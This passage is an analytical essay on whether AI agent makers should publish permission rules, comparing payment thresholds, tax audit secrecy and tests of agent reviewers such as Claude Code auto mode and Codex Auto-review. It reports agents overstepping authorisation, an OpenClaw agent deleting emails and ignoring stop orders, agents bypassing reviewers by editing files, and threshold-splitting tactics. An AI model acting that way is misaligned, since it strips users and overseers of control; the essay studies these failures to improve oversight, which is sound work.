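Congress made the splitting itself a crime, in section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for bank examiners, explains that nobody may structure transactions, or cause a bank not to file a report, in order to evade the reporting requirement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It rises to ten if the person is also breaking another federal law, or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

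The offence depends on the customer's purpose. A shopkeeper who takes in $9,500 every Saturday may deposit it all, but one who takes in $10,500 and holds back $600 to avoid the report commits a crime, even if all the money came from honest sales.

This makes structuring hard to count, because the two deposits look much the same to the bank. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025), but that total covers every kind of suspicion. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* lists four convictions for fiscal year 2026, possibly for only part of the year. Prosecutors have to prove the customer's purpose, so there could be far more structuring than convictions.

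Financial institutions still filed 20.5 million reports under the rule in fiscal 2024, so many people who handle large amounts of cash either don't know the threshold or don't bother to avoid it. Inflation partly explains the volume. GAO calculates that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept pace with prices, and that an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. If nobody updated the invoice agent's $200 limit, the owner would likewise get more and more prompts about ordinary bills as prices rose.

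An agent maker can't make splitting a crime, as the law behind the $10,000 rule does. The owner could forbid splitting in her contracts with suppliers, but she would have to notice it to enforce the ban. So whoever writes a private permission rule has to deal with splitting mostly through the rule's design.

### When a bank has to ask the customer

Payment rules are a closer parallel than cash reports, because they set when a person must confirm a transaction before it goes through. In the EU, Regulation 2018/389 (European Commission, 2018) normally requires "strong customer authentication". The customer must give proof from at least two of three categories: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a card or phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

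The regulation lets banks and other payment firms skip this step for certain payments. Anyone can read the exact limits on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website.

| Exempt payment | Most per payment | Limit since the last authentication | Highest card fraud rate the firm may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in person | €50 | €150 in earlier payments, or five payments in a row | No set rate |
| Small remote payment | €30 | €100 in earlier payments, or five earlier payments | No set rate |
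| Low-risk remote payment | €100 | None | 0.13% |
| Low-risk remote payment | €250 | None | 0.06% |
| Low-risk remote payment | €500 | None | 0.01% |

The limits in the third column restrict what a thief can gain from knowing the first figure. If the bank counts payments, a thief who makes only €50 contactless payments with a stolen card can make five, worth €250, before the card needs a PIN. If the bank uses the running total, the thief can make four, because the €150 limit applies only to earlier payments. Waiting a day doesn't help, because the count restarts only when someone authenticates.

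The exemption for low-risk remote payments has no running total, but it has two other conditions. First, the firm's own fraud rate must be low enough. A firm with a card fraud rate of 0.05%, for example, can use the exemption for payments up to €250 but not for a payment of €400. The limits for bank transfers are stricter, from 0.015% down to 0.005%. Second, the firm must analyse each payment as it happens and find no warning signs, such as malware, a known type of fraud, unusual spending or an abnormal location.

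If a firm's fraud rate exceeds the reference rate for two quarters in a row, the firm has to stop using the exemption for payments in that range. It can start again after one quarter at or below the rate. An agent maker could similarly raise the $200 limit only while mistaken and fraudulent payments stayed below a published rate, and lower it when they didn't.

The regulation publishes the threshold amounts and the types of warning sign, but each firm builds its own scoring system and doesn't have to show it to customers. Auditors review the methodology, the model and the reported fraud rates at least once a year, and regulators can ask for the full audit report. The auditor must come from outside the firm in the first year and at least every three years after that.

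### Six payments of $190

The invoice agent's current rule is "ask above $200 per payment", so a known supplier can send six bills of $190 and collect $1,140 without the agent asking the owner.

Now suppose the rule is "ask once the day's total passes $200". The first $190 payment goes through. The second would bring the total to $380, so the agent asks. The supplier knows this rule as well as the first one, but can take only $190 that day without the owner's approval.

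A daily total has the same weakness as the $10,000 cash rule, because a supplier can stay under it by sending one bill a day. To prevent this, the agent could do what European banks do and keep a running total that resets only when the owner approves something.

| Rule | Six $190 bills in one day | One $190 bill a day for six days |
|---|---|---|
| Ask above $200 per payment | Never asks | Never asks |
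| Ask once the day's total passes $200 | Asks at the second bill | Never asks |
| Ask once the total since the last approval passes $200 | Asks at the second bill | Asks at the second bill |

Under the third rule, a supplier who has read every word can take at most $200 before the owner sees a request.

The third rule also interrupts honest business more often. If a cleaner bills $190 every week and the owner always approves, the agent will ask about every second bill. Raising the total to $1,000 would cut this to one bill in six, but it would also let up to $1,000 go out unapproved.

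The owner also has to decide whose payments count toward the total. If the agent keeps one total for the whole business, it may ask about a harmless $30 bill from a florist because other suppliers have used up the allowance. If it keeps a separate total for each payee, someone who controls two approved companies can bill from both. The rule about new payees limits this problem, since the owner has to approve each company once.

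### What the fraud figures show

In 2024, the fraud rate for card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) was twice as high without strong authentication as with it, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB).

This doesn't necessarily mean that criminals aim for the exemptions, because the unauthenticated payments include very different kinds of transaction. In-person contactless payments are among the safest. In the second half of 2024, their fraud rate rounded to 0.00% of value, compared with 0.007% for all in-person card payments over the year. Europe's contactless limits are public and easy to exploit with a stolen card, but thieves get very little out of them because they need the physical card and the limits keep each theft small.

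Fraud is far more common in remote payments. In the second half of 2024, the rate was about 0.11% for small remote card payments and about 0.08% for payments that firms had judged low-risk. The EBA and ECB note that most exempt remote payments have higher fraud rates than card payments overall (0.033%), and suggest that fraudsters may be adapting their attacks to common exemptions.

That comparison isn't very fair to the exemptions, because the overall figure includes payments made in shops. The rate for all remote card payments in 2024 was 0.091%. Small remote payments did slightly worse than that and low-risk ones slightly better, even though the low-risk exemption allows payments of up to €500 and the small-payment exemption stops at €30. Firms' private screening may explain this, but firms also choose which payments to put through it, and the figures can't separate the effect of the screening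 from the effect of that choice.

Such comparisons can mislead, as bank transfers show. Authenticated transfers have a higher fraud rate than exempt ones, but this doesn't mean that authentication causes fraud. Firms ask for it on larger and riskier transfers, and many exempt transfers are between accounts held by the same customer.

In 2024, about 74% of transfer fraud by value came from criminals who manipulated the payer into sending the money, which doesn't require getting around a threshold. When the bank asks for confirmation, the victim gives it. Similarly, a criminal who can persuade the invoice agent's owner to approve a false bill doesn't need to know that the limit is $200.

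The report doesn't break fraud down by payment size. If thieves were using the published limits as a guide, fraudulent payments should cluster just under €30 and €50, and a regulator with access to individual transactions could check this. There is also no group of European firms with secret limits to compare against. The figures are good evidence that a published threshold can coexist with very little fraud, but they can't show how much less fraud there would have been if the limits were secret.

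### Britain drops its fixed limit

Until March 2026, the UK's version of the contactless rule let firms skip authentication for payments of up to £100, within a running total of £300 or a maximum of five payments in a row. On March 19 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British payment firms, removed all three limits. The new text, in the FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025), lets a firm skip authentication for any contactless payment it identifies "as posing a low level of risk".

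According to the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025), the regulator wanted the decision to support economic growth and let firms respond to inflation and new technology. It didn't argue that thieves had been exploiting the published limits, and it expected most firms to keep them for the time being.

Of the 155 members of the public who responded, 84% opposed the idea, and many were worried about fraud. The FCA replied that most objections assumed firms would raise or remove their limits, which it considered fairly unlikely in the short term. Firms still have to reimburse most customers for unauthorised payments, so they lose money if they are careless. Several payments companies supported the change but wanted to keep a common limit for single payments, because different limits at different banks would confuse customers and shops.

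British customers can no longer find the limit in the law and have to rely on their banks to tell them. The regulator, the FCA, will judge firms more by their results. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the FCA's guidance treats a significant rise in fraud as a possible sign that a firm is processing payments that don't qualify for the exemption.

If British banks split between announcing a limit and relying on an unannounced risk score, comparing their fraud rates would test more directly whether publishing a number helps thieves. The test would be imperfect because the banks would also differ in their customers and fraud controls.

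Most of the large high street banks already let customers choose their own contactless limit, but fewer than 1% of the customers who could change it do so, according to an industry figure in the FCA's consultation. If an agent maker relied on owners to replace the default $200 with a private figure, few of them would probably do it.

### The secret tax audit formula

The IRS, by contrast, keeps its formula for selecting audits secret. It scores tax returns with the formula and uses the scores to help decide which ones to audit. Section 6103 of the tax code lets the agency withhold its selection standards if the Treasury determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. This protection is separate from the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for enforcement methods.

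Taxpayers can read the rules on what they owe, and only the formula for selecting returns to audit is secret, so an honest person can comply without knowing the formula. The invoice agent's owner does need to know the threshold, because it determines what the agent will do with her money.

The formula is also much harder to probe than a payment limit. An employee can find the invoice agent's limit by submitting ten bills. Most people file one tax return a year, and someone who claims a doubtful deduction and hears nothing can't tell whether the formula missed it or the agency had too few auditors, so they might learn almost nothing even after ten years.

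It is hard to say how much tax this secrecy protects. A proper test would compare taxpayers who knew the formula with similar taxpayers who didn't, and the IRS has good reasons not to run one.

People also respond to secret rules, but they have to guess what the rules are. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) points to the large amount of online advice on how to raise a credit score whose formula is unpublished. In Germany, volunteers collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret score of SCHUFA, the country's credit bureau.

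### The cost of making people guess

Researchers call this subject strategic classification. In Hardt and colleagues' 2016 model, an organisation announces a rule for approving or denying people. People then change whatever the rule measures if they would gain more from approval than they would lose by changing. The organisation expects this and picks the rule that will produce the fewest mistakes after everyone has reacted.

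Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose honest credit score is at least 600. Anyone can add up to 30 points by opening extra credit cards, without becoming more likely to repay. If the lender publishes a pass mark of 600, people with honest scores as low as 570 will get through. If it publishes 630, everyone with an honest score of at least 600 can still pass and nobody else can, so the lender approves exactly the people it wanted even though its rule is public.

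The main result is that an organisation that knows how hard it is to game a rule can design a public one that withstands gaming, so it doesn't need secrecy to keep the rule accurate. The burden falls partly on honest applicants, such as someone with a score of 610 who now has to open cards she doesn't need.

Ghalme and colleagues ask what happens if the lender adopts the 630 rule but keeps it secret. Applicants then estimate the pass mark from the results of people they know. Suppose they conclude that it is 620. A woman with an honest score of 605 adds 15 points, stops at 620 and gets rejected. A man with 622 thinks he already qualifies, so he does nothing and also gets rejected. The lender turns away everyone with an honest score from 600 to 629, all of whom would have passed if it had published the rule.

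The applicants' estimate was only 10 points too low, but it affected people across a 30-point range. This happens because people stop as soon as they think they have done enough, so many end up just short of the real threshold. Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the lender's error rate when people guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it. They prove a condition under which this price is positive, and it was sometimes quite large in their experiments on synthetic data and a large set of real loan requests. Secrecy could do the most harm to applicants with few social connections, who have fewer results to learn from.

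Secrecy can also help the lender, because wrong guesses about its rule sometimes happen to correct its own mistakes. The result also applies only to a lender that sets its secret rule as if everyone knew it, and a lender that could predict the guesses could allow for them. So the paper doesn't prove that organisations should always publish their rules, but it does identify a drawback of secrecy that they may overlook, which is that they can no longer predict how people will behave.

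Honest suppliers might split bills because they are mistaken about the invoice agent's limit. For example, a plumber who has heard that the agent holds anything above $150 might split a $180 bill in two to get paid on time. The agent would have paid the single bill without asking, and the owner is now left wondering about two odd-looking invoices.

The lender's solution wouldn't work for the $200 limit. Raising the pass mark works because applicants can add only 30 points, but a supplier can easily split an invoice into as many bills as they like. If the maker lowered the limit to $100, a dishonest supplier would send twelve bills of $95 and collect the same $1,140. The rule has to measure something harder to change, such as the total paid since the last approval.

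### Which rules are easy to game

Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that people can game a disclosed rule in fewer situations than companies and governments tend to claim. They look at how closely the rule's measurements match what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can alter those measurements, and whether altering them leads to a wrong decision.

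The amount of a single payment does badly on all of these. The owner cares about how much money leaves her account without good reason, and the size of one bill is a poor guide to that. Suppliers can change the size of a bill at will, so the agent pays bills she would have wanted to see.

Other published rules lead to harmless changes in behavior. Claude Code blocks an agent from deleting a folder without naming it. An agent can get past the block by writing in the actual path, but the reviewer can then see what it is about to delete. A user who knows an agent asks before permanent deletion may tell it to move files to the trash, where she can still recover them.

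The same test applies to the exception that lets the electricity supplier collect up to $1,000 without approval. If the agent recognises the supplier only by name, anyone who has read the exception can put that name on an invoice. If it also checks that the money is going to the supplier's usual bank account, an impostor who knows about the exception still can't get paid.

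## Does publishing the rules make anyone answerable?

Suppose an impostor gets paid through the electricity exception, even though the published rule requires the agent to check the supplier's bank account. The owner can point to the rule and show that the agent broke it. If the maker had kept the rule private, she could only complain that the payment looked wrong. But she can't learn from the published rule how often the agent breaks its rules, what it did that day, or who owes her an explanation.

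### How often the rules fail

For the launch of auto mode in March 2026, Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, or about 40. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders. It did worst on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised. It let 17% of these through, but that is only about nine actions, so the figure is rough (the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%).

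In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer model had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For instance, it might accept a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer already had written instructions to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix that did more good than harm.

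The same rules can also produce very different error rates, which no one could have predicted from reading the rules. The reviewer works in two stages, a quick yes-or-no check and a slower one that reconsiders whatever the quick check flagged. The two checks differ only in their final instruction. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

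The results look better in OpenAI's April 2026 tests of Codex, where Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, but that score covers only three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, it fell to 90.2%. They explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to deny, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. That may well be right, but the miss rate can still be 0.7% or 9.8% depending on which cases the test includes.

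In OpenAI's measurements, Auto-review also approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had already approved. Users approve nearly everything, so the figure shows that the reviewer rarely blocks what users would allow, but not that its approvals were correct.

ChatGPT agent works differently, because OpenAI trained the agent itself to ask for confirmation. Its confirmation rate in July 2025 was 91%, about the same as that of two versions of the older Operator (90.8% and 92.1%). OpenAI also tested some outright bans. The agent refused only 89.0% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, though a user who had read only the ban would reasonably have expected it to refuse all of them. The better of the two Operator versions refused 98%.

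### Why the figures can't be compared

| Product and date | Test cases | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | The reviewer blocks the action | 83% |
| Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic data thefts | The reviewer blocks the action | 94.3% |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | The reviewer denies the request | 90.3% |
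| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | The reviewer denies the request | 99.3% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Actions that need confirmation | The agent asks the user | 91.0% |

In this table, Codex's reviewer misses overeager actions about half as often as Claude Code's, but a buyer can't compare the two rates directly. Anthropic used real actions that an employee had denied or that someone had flagged afterwards, while OpenAI used synthetic ones, and nobody has shown that the two sets are equally hard. The reviewers also have different jobs. A harmful action inside Codex's sandbox never reaches Auto-review, so it can't count as a miss. ChatGPT agent's score measures how often a model asks a person, who may then approve something harmful.

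Outside researchers got far worse results by choosing harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 prompts that made the user's goal clear but left the target or the scope vague. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. The researchers attribute the gap between this and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and don't consider the results contradictory.

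Part of this failure was predictable from the rules. Anthropic had explained that file edits inside the project go ahead without review, and 36.8% of the actions in the study were edits of this kind. When a command-line tool was missing, the agents often edited the underlying files instead, which bypassed the reviewer. But nobody could have predicted from the rules that the reviewer would also miss 70.3% of the overreaching actions that did reach it and block 31.9% of the harmless ones.

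A reviewer can fail even with a good rule. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard command whose effect depends on a file in the project. In one project it deletes only files that the agent can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart, however carefully its maker has worded the rule on deletion.

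Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with its own rules but an OpenAI model as the reviewer. On 682 programming tasks, 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the agent needed no approval. On another 102 tasks, in which the researchers hid the harmful behaviour inside a tool the user asked the agent to run, the harm rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. They replaced the built-in reviewer with their own system, which first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and shows the reviewer what changed. Harm fell to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and 6.9% on the second.

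These results don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it, because the reviewer was a different model. The researchers also had an interest in their own system doing well. They left Codex out because most of the harms would have happened inside its sandbox.

### Newer results

Anthropic's August 2026 figures are more favourable. Auto mode blocked 89% of a set of dangerous commands, most of which the company's paid testers had approved. In 800 cases the reviewer blocked a command that a tester had approved, and in six cases it approved one that a tester had blocked. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the reviewer. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting.

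The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is more relevant to a buyer than a synthetic test, but users chose their own modes and may have given the agent different work in each.

Anthropic then paid Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to compare the two companies' products. The testers tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result. Willison (2026) would love to believe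 that no attacks succeeded against Claude but wants more independent confirmation.

That zero was probably due mostly to the models. With approvals bypassed and no added safeguards, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. OpenAI's results also depend heavily on which model is acting. According to Tenten, a developer site, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved in unintended ways in 22.0% of OpenAI's internal computer-use tests and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 2.4%. Auto-review cut these rates to 4.3% and 1.8%, preventing most of the older model's failures but only a quarter of the newer one's. A user who upgraded would therefore be safer even if the permission rules stayed the same.

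OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra is much less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. It cautions that scores in older cards generally aren't comparable with the new ones, because the tests, policies and graders all change. The 91.0% from 2025 therefore can't be a baseline for OpenAI's progress.

### Should makers publish rules or error rates?

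Someone deciding how closely to watch an agent will often find the error rate more useful than further detail about the rules. Suppose the invoice agent asks before it pays any supplier whose bank details have changed, and forgers send six such invoices a year. If the detector misses 17% of them, the agent will pay about one forgery a year. An owner who has read only the rule will think she is safe from all six. Knowing the miss rate would give her a reason to check changed accounts by phone.

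But an error rate is hard to interpret without the rule. Testers must decide which actions the agent should have stopped, and if the maker doesn't publish that standard, a score of 99% could reflect a strict rule that the agent follows or a lax one that rarely applies. A maker can also improve its score by picking easy cases, as the two figures for Auto-review suggest. Customers can't easily check a miss rate, but anyone with a test account can check whether the agent stops at $200.

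The figures also no longer apply when another company changes the settings. OpenAI lets developers who build on GPT-5.4 write their own confirmation policies. A travel agency that told its booking agent to ask permission less often couldn't rely on OpenAI's tests of the default and would have to run its own.

I think a maker that already publishes its action classes could most usefully add a miss rate for each class, along with the product version and a description of the test cases. OpenAI did part of this when it reported ChatGPT agent's confirmations for critical actions separately. A single average would have hidden how much more reliable the agent was on those actions. But an average doesn't help settle blame after something goes wrong, because a 17% miss rate doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake in that case.

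### Amazon and Kiro's default

Amazon relied on a published default in February 2026, after the Financial Times linked its coding agent Kiro to a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Engadget's headline was "13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools". Amazon called the failure a brief interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It said the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI.

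In a statement that The Decoder (2026) published, the company added that "by default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action" and that users must configure which actions it can take. The company also said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

The engineer's permissions determine what any program running under the engineer's account can change, while Kiro's default determines whether it asks before making a change. The default shows that Amazon hadn't designed Kiro to make changes silently, but not what happened in December. The engineer might have approved the change without reading it closely, or might have turned approvals off, as some Kiro users do. Kiro might also have failed to ask. Only a record of the session and its settings could show which happened.

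In the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees described a different cause. They said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which was normally required. One senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests it also saw the lack of a second approver as a weakness. No rule about when Kiro asks its own user for permission would have brought in a second person.

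Outsiders also had trouble establishing how many incidents there were. The newspaper reported a second one. Amazon at first said it hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In March, Fortune (2026) described a similar problem with an internal Amazon document about a series of incidents. The document had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but according to CNBC someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it.

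Amazon was responsible to its cloud customers whether the cause was "user error" or "AI error", because it made the agent and employed the engineer. The distinction would matter much more to an outside company using Kiro. If that company's systems failed, Amazon could cite the published default to argue that the company was to blame.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a computer at home when it deleted her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (reproduced in Willison 2026).

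This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit in the model's working memory. Yue said her instruction disappeared in the process. A screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop while it continued to issue commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

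The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, reports that hundreds of emails were lost because an agent ignored "a critical safety rule set by the user".

Yue's written instruction settled the point left open in Amazon's case, because nobody could argue that she had authorised the deletions. But the rule was her own, and it didn't establish who should answer for the breach. She had trusted a typed instruction to protect a real inbox, and OpenClaw's developers had built software that could drop such an instruction without warning. The company that made the underlying model might share the blame, since the agent also ignored three direct orders to stop. According to Particle's *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, the agent later acknowledged that it had violated her instructions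 and apologised. The apology doesn't make anyone answerable, because an agent can't restore the emails or pay for them.

A deletion rule enforced by software outside the conversation would have survived compaction. If OpenClaw's developers had published such a rule and it had failed, Yue could have held them to it. A clear notice that long conversations may lose instructions would have warned her not to rely on an instruction given in the chat.

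### What users know about unseen activity

Software professionals also find it hard to know what their agents are doing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but 62.6% had doubts about the actions agents reported taking. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to describe their understanding in their own words, called it partial or said they had none.

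One interviewee understood "only observable things", such as the agent's output. Another couldn't tell what a main agent's helpers were doing or what instructions they had. A third had refused several of Codex's requests while fixing a program. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals. Codex might instead have found a harmless alternative, as OpenAI intends it to. The published policy couldn't show which had happened, but a readable log of the session might have.

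Among the 107 practitioners who answered the questions about permissions, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. But 42.1% sometimes skim or skip the reasoning that agents already display, because of time pressure, tiredness or the sheer amount of it. Such a record may therefore be more useful for settling a dispute afterwards than for catching a mistake as it happens.

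The researchers recruited volunteers through their own contacts and social media, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented. The answers are also self-reported. All of the participants worked with software, so a small-business owner who uses an invoice agent would probably understand less than they did.

### What the law requires

Some laws oblige companies to explain their AI systems or publish rules for them, but they cover few ordinary agents.

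The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating permission rules. It applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or decide who gets public benefits. Under Article 13, the provider of such a system must give the organisations that use it instructions covering its accuracy, its known risks and how humans are to oversee it. In effect, those organisations are entitled to something like both the system's error rates and its permission rules.

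Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand its limits, override it, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A system might have trouble meeting that standard if it shows someone hundreds of approval requests a day or continues after three orders to stop.

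These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts. Even then, Article 13 won't require publication, because the instructions go to the customer. An agent that pays invoices or tidies an inbox normally isn't high-risk. But an employer that uses a general-purpose agent to reject job applicants could take on the provider's duties, even if the agent's maker never intended that use.

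European data protection law gives some rights to the person affected. In Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on February 27, 2025 that such a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't follow them. It may be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome.

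The company argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests in the particular case. National law can't rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. Under this form of restricted disclosure, someone outside the company decides what the affected person may see.

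The ruling concerns automated decisions about individuals that have legal or similarly significant effects. An agent that rejected loan applications by itself would probably fall under it, but the invoice agent mostly wouldn't. When the invoice agent asks the owner about a $240 bill, she makes the decision, and a supplier that is a company has no personal data rights of its own. A self-employed plumber has those rights, but would struggle to show that a few days' delay in one payment was significant enough.

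California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, makes large AI developers answerable for the rules they publish. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

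The law also handles secrets sensibly. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An agent maker could do the same voluntarily, for instance by noting that it had cut three paragraphs on recognising forged invoices because they would help forgers. Readers would then know roughly what was missing.

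But SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Hundreds of deleted emails and a 13-hour failure of a tool for tracking cloud spending both fall far below that threshold. A company can comply fully without publishing its rules for when its agent asks before spending money.

The invoice agent's owner would therefore have to rely mainly on her contract and on laws against misleading claims. A published rule helps her because she can show that the maker promised something it didn't deliver. But a published error rate could help the maker. If the maker had announced that its detector misses 17% of forged account changes, it could reply that she knew the risk and used the agent anyway. British card customers rarely have to argue about this, because their banks must refund most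 unauthorised payments whether or not the contactless limit was public.

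## Should users or a common standard set the classes?

If the invoice agent's owner wrote the permission rule herself, she would depend less on the maker's promises. She would know her limit, and a supplier who had read only the maker's defaults wouldn't. A standards body could instead set the action classes for every agent. All the classes would then be public, and makers could keep only their detectors private.

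Michael and Roesner illustrate the case for user rules with passports. A maker might stop its agent from sending passport details to any website except an airline's. That rule would get in the way of someone who books through a specialist travel service, but would be too loose for someone who never wants to share their passport details. A common standard would help users who switch agents, who otherwise have to find out again what the new company means by "high risk".

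### Changing the defaults

Anthropic lets Claude Code users add their own sentences to the four lists that its reviewer model applies. Unless users include the entry "$defaults" in a list, their entries replace all of its built-in rules. Someone who wrote one hard deny rule about customer records and forgot this entry would switch off the built-in ban on sending private data to outside destinations, and would miss any later improvements to the built-in list. One command prints the rules in effect, which would reveal the mistake, and another has an AI model look for ambiguous or redundant entries, but users have to think of running them.

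A company can add rules for all its staff. Employees can't delete these rules, but they can add exceptions, which override soft deny rules. For example, if a company adds a soft deny rule against uploads to public websites, a developer can still allow uploads to the demo page by adding an exception. Anthropic tells companies to put anything that must never happen in a separate deny list, which Claude Code checks before it consults the reviewer model. Claude Code also ignores auto mode settings stored in a project's own folder, because otherwise anyone who shared a project could slip in permission for whatever they wanted the agent to do.

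Codex users can replace the reviewer's policy too. OpenAI suggests that they copy the entire default and edit it, which avoids the problem of the forgotten entry but means they have to update the copy themselves. They can also approve commands in advance by their opening words, as the sizable minority of OpenAI staff did with "python". OpenAI recommends precise entries such as "cargo test", which runs a program's tests, and warns that broad ones often remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to enforce. Trębacz and colleagues' favourite discovery was a configuration file that always allowed a command for starting another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

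Anthropic suspends very broad approvals of this kind while auto mode is on. Narrow ones still apply, so an approved command can run without review even if it ends with a harmful option. Users can prevent this with a setting that sends nearly every command to the reviewer, but they then have to wait for its decisions.

An attacker can benefit from these settings without seeing them. Hidden instructions to run a Python program might work only on the users who approved "python", but the attacker can try them on everyone with almost no effort. A private rule therefore gives its owner extra protection only if it is stricter than the default.

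### What users can control

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions. They looked at how the user states a rule, how the system turns the rule into a form it can apply, and how the system enforces it.

The proposals have three main aims. Twelve try to reduce the user's effort, for instance by accepting ordinary sentences or predicting what the user would want. Eleven give rules a formal structure, which makes their meaning precise. Twelve enforce rules without relying on an AI model's judgment. None achieves all three, although Michael and Roesner think it is technically possible. The aims are in tension, because an ordinary sentence is easy to write but someone or something has to interpret it. No proposal proves that its enforcement software works correctly, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

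In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI by granting permissions, assigning tasks and then trying to take the permissions back. These agents were better than most of the research systems at letting users change their minds, but worse at showing them who was making the decisions.

The Claude chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the action as not requiring approval. Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An unsent draft does little harm, but users could not turn the behaviour off without blocking the tool or giving up approvals. The behaviour also undermines the assumption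 that people know their own rules, because the agent applied a different rule from the one these users had chosen.

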